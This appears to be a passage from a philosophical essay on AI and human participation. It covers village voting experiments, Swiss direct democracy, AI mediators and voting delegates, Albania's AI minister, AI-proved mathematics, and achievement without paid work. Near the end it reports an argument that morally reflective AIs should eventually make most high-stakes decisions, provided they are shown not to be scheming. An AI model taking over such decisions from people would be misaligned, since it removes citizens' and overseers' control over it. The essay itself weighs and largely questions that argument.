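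The villages that voted chose almost the same kinds of general project as the others:

| | Direct vote | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Roads and bridges | 59% | 61% |
| Irrigation | 24% | 19% |
| Water and sanitation | 12% | 13% |
| Other | 6% | 6% |

Each village that voted accounts for about six percentage points, so the gap in irrigation amounts to less than one village.

Villagers were nevertheless much happier where they had voted than where a meeting had decided. Across both projects, the share who said the choice matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share satisfied with the programme was 13 points higher. Where villagers had voted, 84 per cent planned to contribute their own labour, compared with 70 per cent where a meeting had decided.

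The vote did change where some projects would go, placing general projects more often in hamlets near the centre of the village. This mattered because nearly everyone Olken interviewed would rather have a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite one somewhere they couldn't use it. He therefore adjusted for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's hamlet, and whether it was the respondent's favourite on the list. The vote's effect on whether the choice matched people's wishes shrank by about a quarter but remained, as did most of the other effects.

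The women's project provides a further check on whether satisfaction rose among the people who gained a vote, because men had no vote on it. On a scale from 0 to 100, women's answers about whether the project matched their wishes were 7 points higher in the villages that voted, while men's were only 1 point higher. For the general project, on which everyone voted, both women's and men's answers were 10 or 11 points higher.

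Side deals could explain some of this. One village head needed Hamlet Five's support in the next election, so he persuaded Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road for Hamlet Four later. People in Hamlet Four may have been pleased about the promised road rather than the vote. Hardly anyone reported receiving gifts, but where there was a vote, villagers were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had lobbied them. The lobbying may also have convinced them that the winning project was good.

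The satisfaction may not last, either. Olken's team interviewed people before the programme had decided which proposals to fund. The programme later funded only 12 of the 49 general projects. The effects were also strongest in poor villages. In one of the richer villages, voting would have made almost no difference to how fair people thought the choice was.

The experiment also compares a vote with a meeting of local notables. If villagers mainly disliked having notables decide, an AI that they trusted might have pleased them as much as a vote did. (When neighbours ranked the poor, opening the meeting to everyone didn't raise satisfaction.)

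### Citizens and foreigners in Switzerland

Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a popular vote on a law or on public spending. *Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) scores these rights from 1 to 6, with Geneva the weakest at 1.75 and Basel-Landschaft the strongest at 5.69. It then compares the scores with the ratings that more than 6,000 residents gave their satisfaction with life, on a ten-point scale, in interviews from 1992 to 1994.

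People in cantons with strong rights were more satisfied, but this could be because voters there get better policies. To separate the two explanations, Frey and Stutzer used foreign residents, who live under the same policies but can't vote:

| | Weak rights | Strong rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | +0.23 |
| Foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap between them | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 |

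Citizens gain both from the policies of a canton with strong rights (O) and from having the rights (P), so O + P = 0.23. Foreigners gain only from the policies, so O = −0.02. Subtracting gives P = 0.25. Foreigners may be less satisfied for many other reasons, such as living far from their families, but these cancel out as long as they matter equally in cantons with strong and weak rights.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.51. After adjusting for income, health, age and other factors, Frey and Stutzer attribute about two thirds of the benefit of stronger rights to procedural utility. They estimate that having Basel-Landschaft's rights instead of Geneva's raises a citizen's chance of reporting complete satisfaction by about 9 percentage points through procedural utility alone, compared with 6.5 points for being in the top income group instead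 of the bottom one.

The subtraction works only if citizens and foreigners gain equally from the policies. Voters may favour policies that help themselves more than their foreign neighbours. Voters in some Swiss municipalities used to decide individual foreigners' applications for citizenship. The table would look much the same if nobody cared about having a vote but policies in the cantons with strong rights made citizens 0.25 points more satisfied and did nothing for foreigners.

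Frey and Stutzer also found no benefit from voting itself. Citizens were no more satisfied in cantons with higher turnout in national ballots. This may be because people who enjoy voting do it and the rest stay at home, so both groups are content. But the finding weakens the study as evidence that people need to be active. It suggests that they value being able to vote, and they would keep that freedom if they let an AI fill in their ballots.

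### German speakers and French speakers

The cantons with strong rights are mostly German-speaking. Fischer (2005), in *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society*, calculates an average score of 4.7 for German-speaking cantons and 2.8 for French-speaking ones. Comparing cantons with strong and weak rights therefore largely means comparing German speakers with French speakers, who tend to report lower satisfaction with life.

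Fischer's dissertation contains an early version of a reanalysis that she later published with three other economists. In surveys of 3,301 people from 2000 to 2002, stronger direct-democratic rights went with higher life satisfaction, but only before she adjusted for language. The coefficient was 0.049 without language, 0.019 after adjusting for the canton's main language, and −0.009 after adjusting for the household's language. Only the first differed significantly from zero. In the data that Frey and Stutzer had used, adjusting for language cut the coefficient by about half. The published version, *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008), concludes that no robust link remains after adjusting for language. Direct democracy also had no effect on well-being within the language groups.

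This reanalysis concerns the overall link between rights and satisfaction. The comparison between citizens and foreigners might still hold, because any effect of language that is the same for both groups cancels out. But the effect may differ, since a Portuguese builder who moves to Geneva doesn't necessarily start answering questions about his life as a Genevan would. If German-speaking Swiss rate their lives more highly than French-speaking Swiss do, and foreigners give similar answers everywhere, the gap between citizens and foreigners will be wider in German-speaking cantons even if voting rights have no effect on satisfaction. Frey and Stutzer adjusted for the canton's language, but only in a way that assumes it affects both groups equally.

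In *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, the political scientists Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011) studied 5,565 people who had been asked about their satisfaction with both their lives and Swiss democracy. After adjusting for language, religion and cantonal finances in various combinations, they found no substantial effect of direct democracy on life satisfaction. Residents of cantons that held more ballots did seem more satisfied with democracy. Foreigners were less satisfied than citizens with their lives but more satisfied with how Swiss democracy works, which would be surprising if exclusion from it made them unhappy. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the original findings are "not really robust".

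Olken's experiment is much better evidence than the Swiss data because he assigned the votes at random. It suggests that people can like a decision more because they made it themselves, at least for a few months and when the alternative is a meeting of local officials.

### A machine that drafts the compromise

AI can already take over some of the work of collective decisions. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine in the journal *Science*. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions get their legitimacy from free discussion among equals. They tested it on small groups in Britain, who discussed questions such as immigration and the minimum wage.

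Each member of a group first writes down an opinion. One language model then drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The machine presents the most promising draft, the members criticise it, and the machine revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and that the statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's.

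Participants wrote opinions and criticisms whether a person or the machine was drafting, so the result suggests that an AI can replace the mediator but doesn't show whether it can replace the members. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the machine gives participants no information about the issue, and people still have to check that the process is fair and interpret the result.

The agreement it produces may also be shallow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the "common ground" it looks for consists of statements people accept for the purposes of the conversation but may not deeply believe. Two people who disagree about immigration might both accept that their town has too few houses and too few nurses. This narrows the dispute, but they still have to vote or bargain over how many people to admit. One critic, Volpe, objects that Habermas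 never said discussion should aim at consensus, so a machine that maximises agreement may be designed for the wrong goal.

Somebody also has to define agreement. Suppose five people rate two drafts from 1 to 7. Four give the first draft a 7 and the fifth gives it a 1, for an average of 5.8. All five give the second draft a 5. A machine that maximises the average rating picks the first draft, while one that maximises the lowest rating picks the second. The group could discuss which rule it wants, but if the designers have already chosen one, they have settled part of what counts as a good decision.

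### Delegates that vote as their owners would

The Habermas Machine's second model already predicts what each member would think of drafts she never sees. An AI delegate would go further and take part in her place. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a software agent that learns her views and votes on laws for her. *Habermolt* (2026) explores delegating the discussion too. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and few have the time. Delegates could do this work for them.

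Such delegates might represent people better than present methods do. In most Swiss cantons, about half the voters did not vote in the national ballots that Frey and Stutzer studied, and the 48 people at an Indonesian village meeting were hardly a fair sample of the village. A delegate could speak for the day labourer who can't afford to attend.

But delegates that are usually right about their owners can still produce the wrong result. Suppose that 52 per cent of 10,000 citizens would vote for a new tram line, and that each delegate has a 10 per cent chance of voting the wrong way. If the errors are independent, the tram line gets about 51.6 per cent of the vote and almost certainly wins. Now suppose that delegates vote the wrong way for 10 per cent of supporters but only 5 per cent of opponents. They are more accurate overall, yet the tram line gets about 49.2 per cent and loses. If one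 company supplies everybody's delegate, a slight bias of this kind could decide every close vote without any citizen noticing a fault in her own delegate.

Even perfect predictions raise a further problem, because people often make up their minds during a campaign. The opinion that a delegate's owner would have reached may depend on whom she talked to, as with the implant on medical ethics. If delegates have replaced her neighbours too, there may be no conversation to predict. This matters most on new questions, which people have never discussed. A delegate would probably do no harm in voting on whether to repair a bridge that everyone uses.

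A delegate also differs from a ruler because its owner can overrule it. She could read a weekly list of its votes and change any she disliked. If what she values is the right to decide, as the Swiss study suggests, she has lost very little. If she stops reading the list, she still has the right, but the delegate's votes reflect her views less and less.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI called Diella as a "minister" to fight corruption in public procurement, the buying of goods and services by the state. The National Agency for Information Society, a state body, had first built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

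Using AI to award public contracts is appealing because human participation is part of the problem in procurement. An official who awards a road contract can take a bribe from a builder or favour a cousin, whereas software has no personal interest in who wins. Few citizens want to read tenders themselves.

But people build the software and decide what it may do. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that a year after Diella's appointment, the agency that developed it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. The allegation doesn't show that anyone tampered with the AI, but it is a reason a bidder might want to know who could tamper with it.

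Diella's powers are also unclear. Albania's economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to include AI in procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to an undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. This suggests that AI was not yet awarding contracts when she spoke. By November 2026, Diella had appeared in a video presenting a new system of centralised purchasing (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*), and Rama had announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

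In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape a government's decisions. In Albania the government probably still is, so Diella is a poor test of what living under an AI would be like. A proper test would need an AI that made good decisions itself.

### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to object even to an AI that decided well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he discusses a slave whose kind master lets him work, travel and marry as he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is not free, even though nobody interferes with him, because he does all this only with his master's permission and nothing would protect him if the master changed his mind. Pettit calls this *domination*, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not they ever use it.

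This complaint differs from the one about Sen's dictator, who took the worker's choices away. The kindly master's slave may have as many options as a free man, but he has no control over whether he keeps them.

Whether a benevolent AI is a master in this sense depends partly on who can change it. A government or company that can rewrite its instructions has the master's power, however benevolent the AI is. A reliable AI would strengthen its position, since the AI would carry out new orders as faithfully as the old ones.

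Suppose, then, that nobody can rewrite the AI and that it will never want to treat people badly. It would seem less like a master, but in running a country it would still make choices, unlike the climate, which can ruin a farmer but doesn't dominate him because it has no will. It might close a village's Friday market because crowds spread flu, while the villagers think the market is worth a few more cases of flu. The AI means well and may have the medical facts right, but the villagers can only ask it to reconsider. It will listen because it is kind, but it will still decide whether they have a point.

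One reply is that what matters is secure good treatment, and Pettit's slave is badly off because his treatment is insecure. If a master has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning cruel, a slave who serves him for thirty years has about a 26 per cent chance of being treated cruelly. With an AI whose risk is one in 100,000 a year, the chance over thirty years would be about 0.03 per cent. Few democracies have been that safe for their minorities. The philosopher Matthew Kramer makes a similar point with a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but wants only to live quietly alone. It would be strange to call the neighbours unfree because of him.

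The reply also deals with much of what is degrading about the slave's life. He has to watch his master's moods, laugh at his jokes and keep his opinions to himself. People would have no reason to flatter an AI if they knew flattery made no difference.

Yet the giant leaves his neighbours alone, whereas the AI governs. Consider a woman of forty whose parents control all her money and have never refused her anything. She may be certain that they never will and still resent having to ask. Her complaint is about her standing as an adult, and better odds don't answer it. (Some readers may share her resentment only because they can't quite believe that the parents will stay generous, just as some people refused Nozick's machine because they expected it to break down.)

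If Pettit is right, people have to share control over whatever governs them, which is a constitutive reason for participation. But sharing control may require little activity. Pettit compares it to a rider letting the reins hang loose because the horse is going the right way. She is still in charge as long as she would notice a wrong turn and could pull the horse back. An AI could likewise run a country's roads and tenders for years without dominating anyone, if citizens could understand what it was doing, agree that they disliked it, and make it stop.

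Citizens could lose these abilities while keeping the legal right to overrule the AI. If the AI chose every road for thirty years, nobody in the village might still know how to compare two routes or settle a quarrel between hamlets. Letting villagers choose some of the roads would keep them in practice, though a few roads would be worse.

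## Achievement: mathematics proved by AI and lives without paid work

Villagers who let an AI choose every road may lose the skills they need to stay in charge of the AI. A mathematician whose theorem an AI proves first is not under anyone's control, and she gets a result at least as good as her own would have been. If she has still lost something, it is probably the chance to prove the theorem herself, which philosophers discuss as achievement. Mathematics is a good place to look for this loss because AI has come closer to delivering the result there than in almost any other field, and a computer can check that the result is correct.

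### 722 papers and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on open problems by a model it had not made public, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group stands for one problem, the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

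Six weeks later AI helped to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It implies that a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is never wrong by much more than that number's square root. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved it. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), he released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than an ordinary paper. The next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had verified every step.

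Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem. He says he steered Claude to a promising starting point and Claude far outpaced him near the end. He announced the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it, and he intends to work on understanding it and explaining it to others.

### Having a proof, understanding it and finding it

People can have a proof that nobody understands, and they can understand a proof that nobody but a machine found. Recent mathematics has examples of most combinations:

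| | Who found the proof | Whether people understood it |
|---|---|---|
| André–Oort conjecture (2021) | Three mathematicians | Yes |
| William Thurston's early theorems on foliations | One mathematician | Few did |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (2026) | AI | Yes, after experts unpacked it |
| Riemann hypothesis (2026) | AI, with a mathematician's guidance | Not when Alpöge announced it |

For some purposes, having the proof is enough. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a quick test for whether a number is prime, and showed that it is always correct if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge and Claude's proof also covers that form, so people can rely on Miller's test without reading any of the proof's 17 million lines.

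But many mathematicians say that results were never their main goal. Collas (2026) calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes a similar remark by Thurston, a leading geometer of the twentieth century, who had learned this from his own success. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that as a young man he quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, but was much worse at explaining the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the subject, and research on it died out.

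Bessis did something similar on a smaller scale. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk, and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would do it, but now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's reason to prove it.

An unreadable proof of a great conjecture could do the same to a whole field. Four months before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, warned an audience in Philadelphia that a computer would soon verify a major result that no human could explain. He was right, but people can sometimes come to understand such a proof later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already made sense of an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, and that one mathematician called the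 implications "staggering".

In an essay that Understanding AI describes, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library containing a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find and explain any of them. He thinks mathematicians would be wildly excited and would keep asking questions until they understood the answers. With such a library, people would still have as much to do as any student does. An AI can't understand a proof for someone, just as it can't enjoy a novel for her. So if the purpose of mathematics is understanding, people have to take part, though they don't have to find the proofs themselves.

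Tarik Aougab of Haverford College wants to go further. In *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), he considers the view that only the pursuit of truth matters, which seems to imply that society should divide its money for mathematics among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how much truth each produces. He replies that mathematics is by definition a human practice. But this definition doesn't show that people must do mathematics, just as defining health as self-management wouldn't show that patients must manage their own care. His stronger premise is that, whatever people want from mathematics, they can't achieve it themselves unless some of them have the time and opportunity to study mathematics.

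### A Fields medallist who takes no students

Jacob Tsimerman, one of the three mathematicians who completed the proof of the André–Oort conjecture, received a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, in July 2026. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he says that when he is close to a problem, "you just want to win", and admits that truth and beauty do not drive him from day to day.

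Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students. He expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he fears that a student who starts a conventional project now would be preparing for a career that may not exist. He has moved much of his effort to AI safety and joined OpenAI's safety team. He has pointed out that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem-solving and may not want to continue if machines take that over.

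His decision combines two worries, one about jobs and the other about whether the work would still be worth doing. Either worry could explain the results of a survey of early-career mathematicians by doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 70 per cent were reconsidering an academic future and 76.3 per cent expected more difficulty in getting an academic post. Some of them may love the subject as much as ever but doubt that anyone will pay them to do it.

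AI may also spoil the training of mathematicians. Tsimerman's supervisor at Princeton, Peter Sarnak, used to give him a hard problem, wait a few months until he reported no progress, and then give him another. Sarnak wanted him to learn where the difficulties lie, which he thinks people learn best by failing. Supervisors usually start students on easier problems, which AI can now solve in an afternoon. Like the schoolchildren who practised with a chatbot, a student learns little from a solution she didn't struggle for.

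Other mathematicians are more hopeful. Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, answers a despairing undergraduate with the advice to keep calm and carry on studying. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, told reporters that people would supply the theories and AI the technical details. Some of the more than twenty mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed already worked that way. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, used to face a 500-page textbook whenever he needed a tool from an unfamiliar area, without knowing whether it would help. AI now directs him to the pages he needs, and he reads them with more enthusiasm. (These interviews date from July, before OpenAI's 722 papers and the Riemann proof.)

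Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, accept that mathematicians will have to give up an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first. They propose that universities hire people on the evidence of talks, discussions and oral examinations, because a list of theorems no longer shows whether someone understands a subject. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants his colleagues to stop asking what will happen to mathematics, as if they were spectators, and to decide what they want to happen. Even when proofs take almost no effort to produce, somebody has to say which of them are interesting. If no ranking of interesting questions exists until mathematicians have argued about it, their participation will still be needed to choose what to prove, however good AI gets at proving it.

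Understanding mathematics and choosing questions are both worthwhile, but neither replaces what Tsimerman enjoyed, which was solving a problem that no one else could solve.

### What makes something an achievement

In *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI*, Tasioulas (2024) defines achievement as exercising our powers in meeting difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. The harder the challenge and the better the end, the greater the achievement. He considers achievement the main thing that makes work good in itself. He also warns academics against assuming that jobs requiring no degree offer little achievement, since the problem with such jobs is often the pay and conditions.

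The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a slightly different account in her book *Achievement* (2015). She says an achievement consists of a difficult process and its product, and the person must bring about the product competently, not by fluke. She doesn't require the product to be worth anything. Climbing a mountain can be an achievement even if the climber only ends up on a piece of rock she could have reached by helicopter, because the climb was hard and she did it well.

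The difference between the two accounts matters a great deal once machines do everything better than people. On Bradford's account, people can keep achieving things as long as they can find something difficult to do. On Tasioulas's account, they also need an end worth pursuing, and worthwhile ends may be scarce if AI has already cured the diseases and proved the theorems. On both accounts, a mathematician who had Nozick's result machine prove her theorem would have no reason to be proud of it.

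### Danaher and Nyholm's four conditions

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, the philosophers Danaher and Nyholm build on Bradford to examine how automation might take achievement out of paid work. They list four things that make an achievement greater, any of which a machine can interfere with: the value of what a person produces, her own contribution to producing it, the effort and time she puts in, and whether she does it voluntarily.

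*The value of the product.* Most workers produce one part of something larger. A legal secretary who only staples documents may contribute to an important case, but her own part is trivial. A mathematician who only corrects the references in an AI's proof of a major theorem contributes in about the same way.

*The person's contribution.* Danaher and Nyholm contrast Bill Gates with a lottery winner, who did nothing to become rich except buy a ticket. Somebody who pastes open problems into a model and gets results on one in eleven is closer to the lottery winner, though her odds are better. But Alpöge chose the approach and worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, so he has a good claim to a share in the proof, even though he couldn't have written the ending.

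AI can remove the effort from an achievement. Tsimerman began work on the André–Oort conjecture as a graduate student, and he and his colleagues proved it more than ten years later. Etingof and Gerovitch say that a language model can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. Automation can also leave the effort in place but make it pointless. Danaher and Nyholm describe an Amazon warehouse worker who hurries along a route that an algorithm has planned and doesn't dare to improve on it. She may go home exhausted without having solved any problem.

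*Whether it is voluntary.* Danaher and Nyholm base their case mainly on the first three conditions, but the warehouse worker's work also seems less voluntary, since she decides so little of what she does.

How much people lose therefore depends on how they divide the work with the machine. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish people who plan work for machines to carry out, people who keep the machines running, and people who carry out the machines' plans. Neckrasov belongs to the first group. He begins with a picture of the project and its methods, then tells the AI what to read and which details to fill in. A person in the third group might have the same job title and salary as someone in the first but achieve almost nothing.

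### Whether the gaps add up to a loss

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that Danaher and Nyholm could be making either a weak claim, that automation removes some opportunities for achievement at work, or a strong one, that it leaves fewer overall. If AI took the interesting problems out of forty jobs in a company and made fifty others more interesting, only the weak claim would be true.

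Scripter thinks only the strong claim would be a serious worry, and that nobody has shown it to be true. That claim depends on the premise that automation destroys more opportunities than it creates, which philosophers can't establish without empirical evidence. He also finds the warehouse worker an odd example, presumably because fetching boxes was not much of an achievement even when she planned the route herself. Her loss is better described as a loss of autonomy.

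His objection is fair, but it depends on people being able to move to new tasks that AI can't yet do. Mathematicians used to be confident that they could. Understanding AI quotes Jordan Ellenberg, who wrote in 2014 that whenever computers took over a piece of research, mathematicians would reclassify it as computation and move on. Several mathematicians now say that AI won't be able to invent new theories. Tsimerman replies that people said the same about research problems, and before that about competition problems. If he is right, new tasks will keep appearing, and AI will take them over at shorter and shorter intervals. A student needs several years to become good at a new kind of task, so eventually AI would take it over before the student could achieve anything in it.

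It also matters whether AI takes the tasks people dislike or the ones they enjoy. In 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. For 46 per cent of the tasks, the workers liked the idea of handing them to an AI agent, even after thinking about job losses and less enjoyable work. The researchers then matched the tasks with what start-up companies were building, and about 41 per cent of the matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate. This isn't surprising, since companies look for expensive tasks that AI can technically do. In mathematics, AI companies started with the famous open problems, the part of the work that people like Tsimerman enjoyed most.

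### Chess, cycling and surgery

People who want to reassure mathematicians about AI usually mention chess, which has flourished although computers play it better. People also still run races, although cars are faster. Sports even ban machines to protect the achievement. In 2016 cycling's governing body suspended the Belgian rider Femke Van den Driessche for six years after officials found a motor hidden in a bicycle prepared for her. Nothing useful is lost by banning motors, because spectators don't need anyone to get up the hill sooner.

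This didn't console Lee Sedol, the South Korean world champion with whom Danaher and Nyholm begin their article. He lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo at the board game Go in 2016 and retired in 2019, because even as the number one human player he would no longer be at the top. Players can still compete to beat other people, but they can no longer be the best there is, and Tsimerman sounds as if he cares more about being the best.

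Once a mathematical problem is solved, nobody else can be the first to solve it, whereas every chess game starts from the same position and last year's champion has to win again this year. Nobody can now be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and each of OpenAI's 372 groups of results leaves people slightly fewer problems to solve first.

Even for Tsimerman, being first isn't the only reason to do mathematics. When he was twelve, he got most of the problems in the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad wrong. Afterwards he found a blackboard at the University of Toronto and worked for hours on one of the geometry questions until he solved it. He was delighted, although the examiners already knew the answer. Adults could do mathematics in the same spirit by agreeing not to look up the AI's proof until they had tried for a year, and some probably will.

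If AI can prove theorems, mathematicians may have to do mathematics unpaid in their spare time, because governments and universities pay them at least partly for results. Spectators and sponsors, by contrast, pay professional chess players for the contest. Understanding AI mentions a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

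The reply from chess fails for work that other people depend on. Suppose a surgeon performs 200 operations a year, and 3 per cent of her patients suffer a serious complication, compared with 1 per cent for a robot. If the hospital keeps her on so that she can keep achieving things, four more patients a year will suffer a serious complication. She may find the work as hard as ever and do it as well as any human could, but its purpose is to make patients well, and the robot would do that better.

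The achievement here is spoiled because her patients lose out, not because she is replaceable. People have always achieved things that someone else would otherwise have done. Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus even though Isaac Newton had already done so. A firefighter who carries a child out of a burning house has saved the child, even if a colleague was ready to go in.

Many jobs fall between the surgeon's and the chess player's. A joiner may take forty hours to make a table as good as the factory's. Nobody suffers if he continues, as long as customers know what they are paying for. Tasioulas doubts that this would work for a whole economy. If governments restricted AI to preserve jobs, he says, people would know that it could do the same work far more efficiently, and they would keep feeling that their work was pointless. He compares them to workers in the unnecessary jobs that the Soviet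 government created, and in what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs". The joiner avoids their position only if his customers want a table that a person made, and don't buy it just out of pity or because the law forbids the factory.

### How people fare without a job

If such jobs don't solve this problem, people will have to find achievement outside paid work or do without it. A September 2026 review co-authored by the philosopher Iason Gabriel covers four groups who already live without paid work or could afford to: unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and spouses who depend on a partner's income. According to the review, their well-being depends on whether they chose their situation, what they do in place of work, and the social context.

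The best-known study of unemployment was done in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930 and left most families without work. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half within two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues had expected people to use their free time. Jahoda later argued that, besides money, a job gives people things such as a timetable, company outside the family and a share in a common purpose.

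Whether people choose to stop working makes a large difference. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein found in German data that people who retired voluntarily were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before, while those forced to retire by circumstances were less satisfied. Both groups had stopped working, so the lack of work can't by itself explain the drop.

The clearest evidence for the effect of social context comes from another German study, in which Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed long-term unemployed people into retirement. These people became markedly more satisfied when they retired, though they had no job before or after and their daily lives hardly changed. Almost the only thing that changed was what society called them. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect, and people might be spared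 it if nobody expected anyone to work.

Lottery winners offer limited evidence on whether money without work harms people, because most of them keep working. Swedish researchers found that winners earned only about $1,100 less a year for every $100,000 they won. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade. Dependent spouses offer another comparison, although many homemakers work all day without pay. Judith Treas and colleagues compared married women in 28 countries and found that homemakers were slightly happier than wives with full-time jobs and about as happy as those with part-time jobs.

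### A society that needs nobody's work

All these people live in societies where most adults have to work, which limits what we can learn from them about a society where nobody has to. Living without a job would be easier in some ways in that society, because people wouldn't have to explain why they didn't have one and wouldn't be poorer than their neighbours as a result.

Others count against it. A retired nurse can look back on forty years of caring for people, and she may enjoy her garden partly because she feels she has earned it. A twenty-year-old who goes straight from school into a comfortable pension has no such work to look back on. The homemaker's children need her, at least until an AI can do what she does for them. Even the lottery winner knows he could go back to his old firm and be useful.

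Marienthal comes closest in one way, because almost the whole village was out of work together. Sharing unemployment did not keep people from becoming apathetic. But the villagers were also very poor and were waiting for jobs to return, so nobody can tell from their case what would have happened if the factory had kept producing cloth without them and sent them the profits.

The surveys also measure how satisfied people are, which may not be the same as how good their lives are. If achievement makes a life better even for someone who doesn't feel its absence, a person who has never attempted anything difficult could rate her life eight out of ten and still lack something important. Hedonists would deny that she lacks anything.

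In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would one day hardly need to work. He called the idle rich of his own time an "advance guard" for everyone else, and he thought most of them had failed disastrously at living without work. But they had the comfort of being richer than other people, which a workless society couldn't offer to everybody.

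## Handing the value questions to AI

Surveys and experiments cannot show whether Keynes's idle rich were missing something that mattered, or whether a prisoner has had justice if a machine chose his sentence. Some people therefore propose putting such questions to AI. They argue that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while philosophers still disagree about justice after more than two thousand years.

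In *Can AI do philosophy?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in July 2026, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that people could ever make an AI that can answer important moral questions correctly. He thinks AIs that fell short would still probably get closer than people do. One of his reasons is that people already know things they can't check, such as that stars go on existing after they leave the visible universe, or that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. He argues that evolution made our ancestors intelligent without selecting them for skill at philosophy, and that some ability to answer such questions came with that intelligence, whereas AI developers could aim at the ability directly.

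In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that such AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He would first want strong evidence that they aren't scheming, and a record of good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company. One of his replies to the worry that this would disenfranchise people is that, on several plausible views, a decision procedure is good if it produces good decisions, whether or not voters had a say. But whether participation is part of what makes self-government good is one of the questions in dispute, and anyone who accepts this reply has already decided that it isn't, so they don't need to ask an AI.

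### Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog attributes the more promising of two plans to Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed forecasts about advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One AI's rules might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another's might favor simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting. They would then ask the AI that did best the questions whose answers can't be checked, or combine the answers of the best few.

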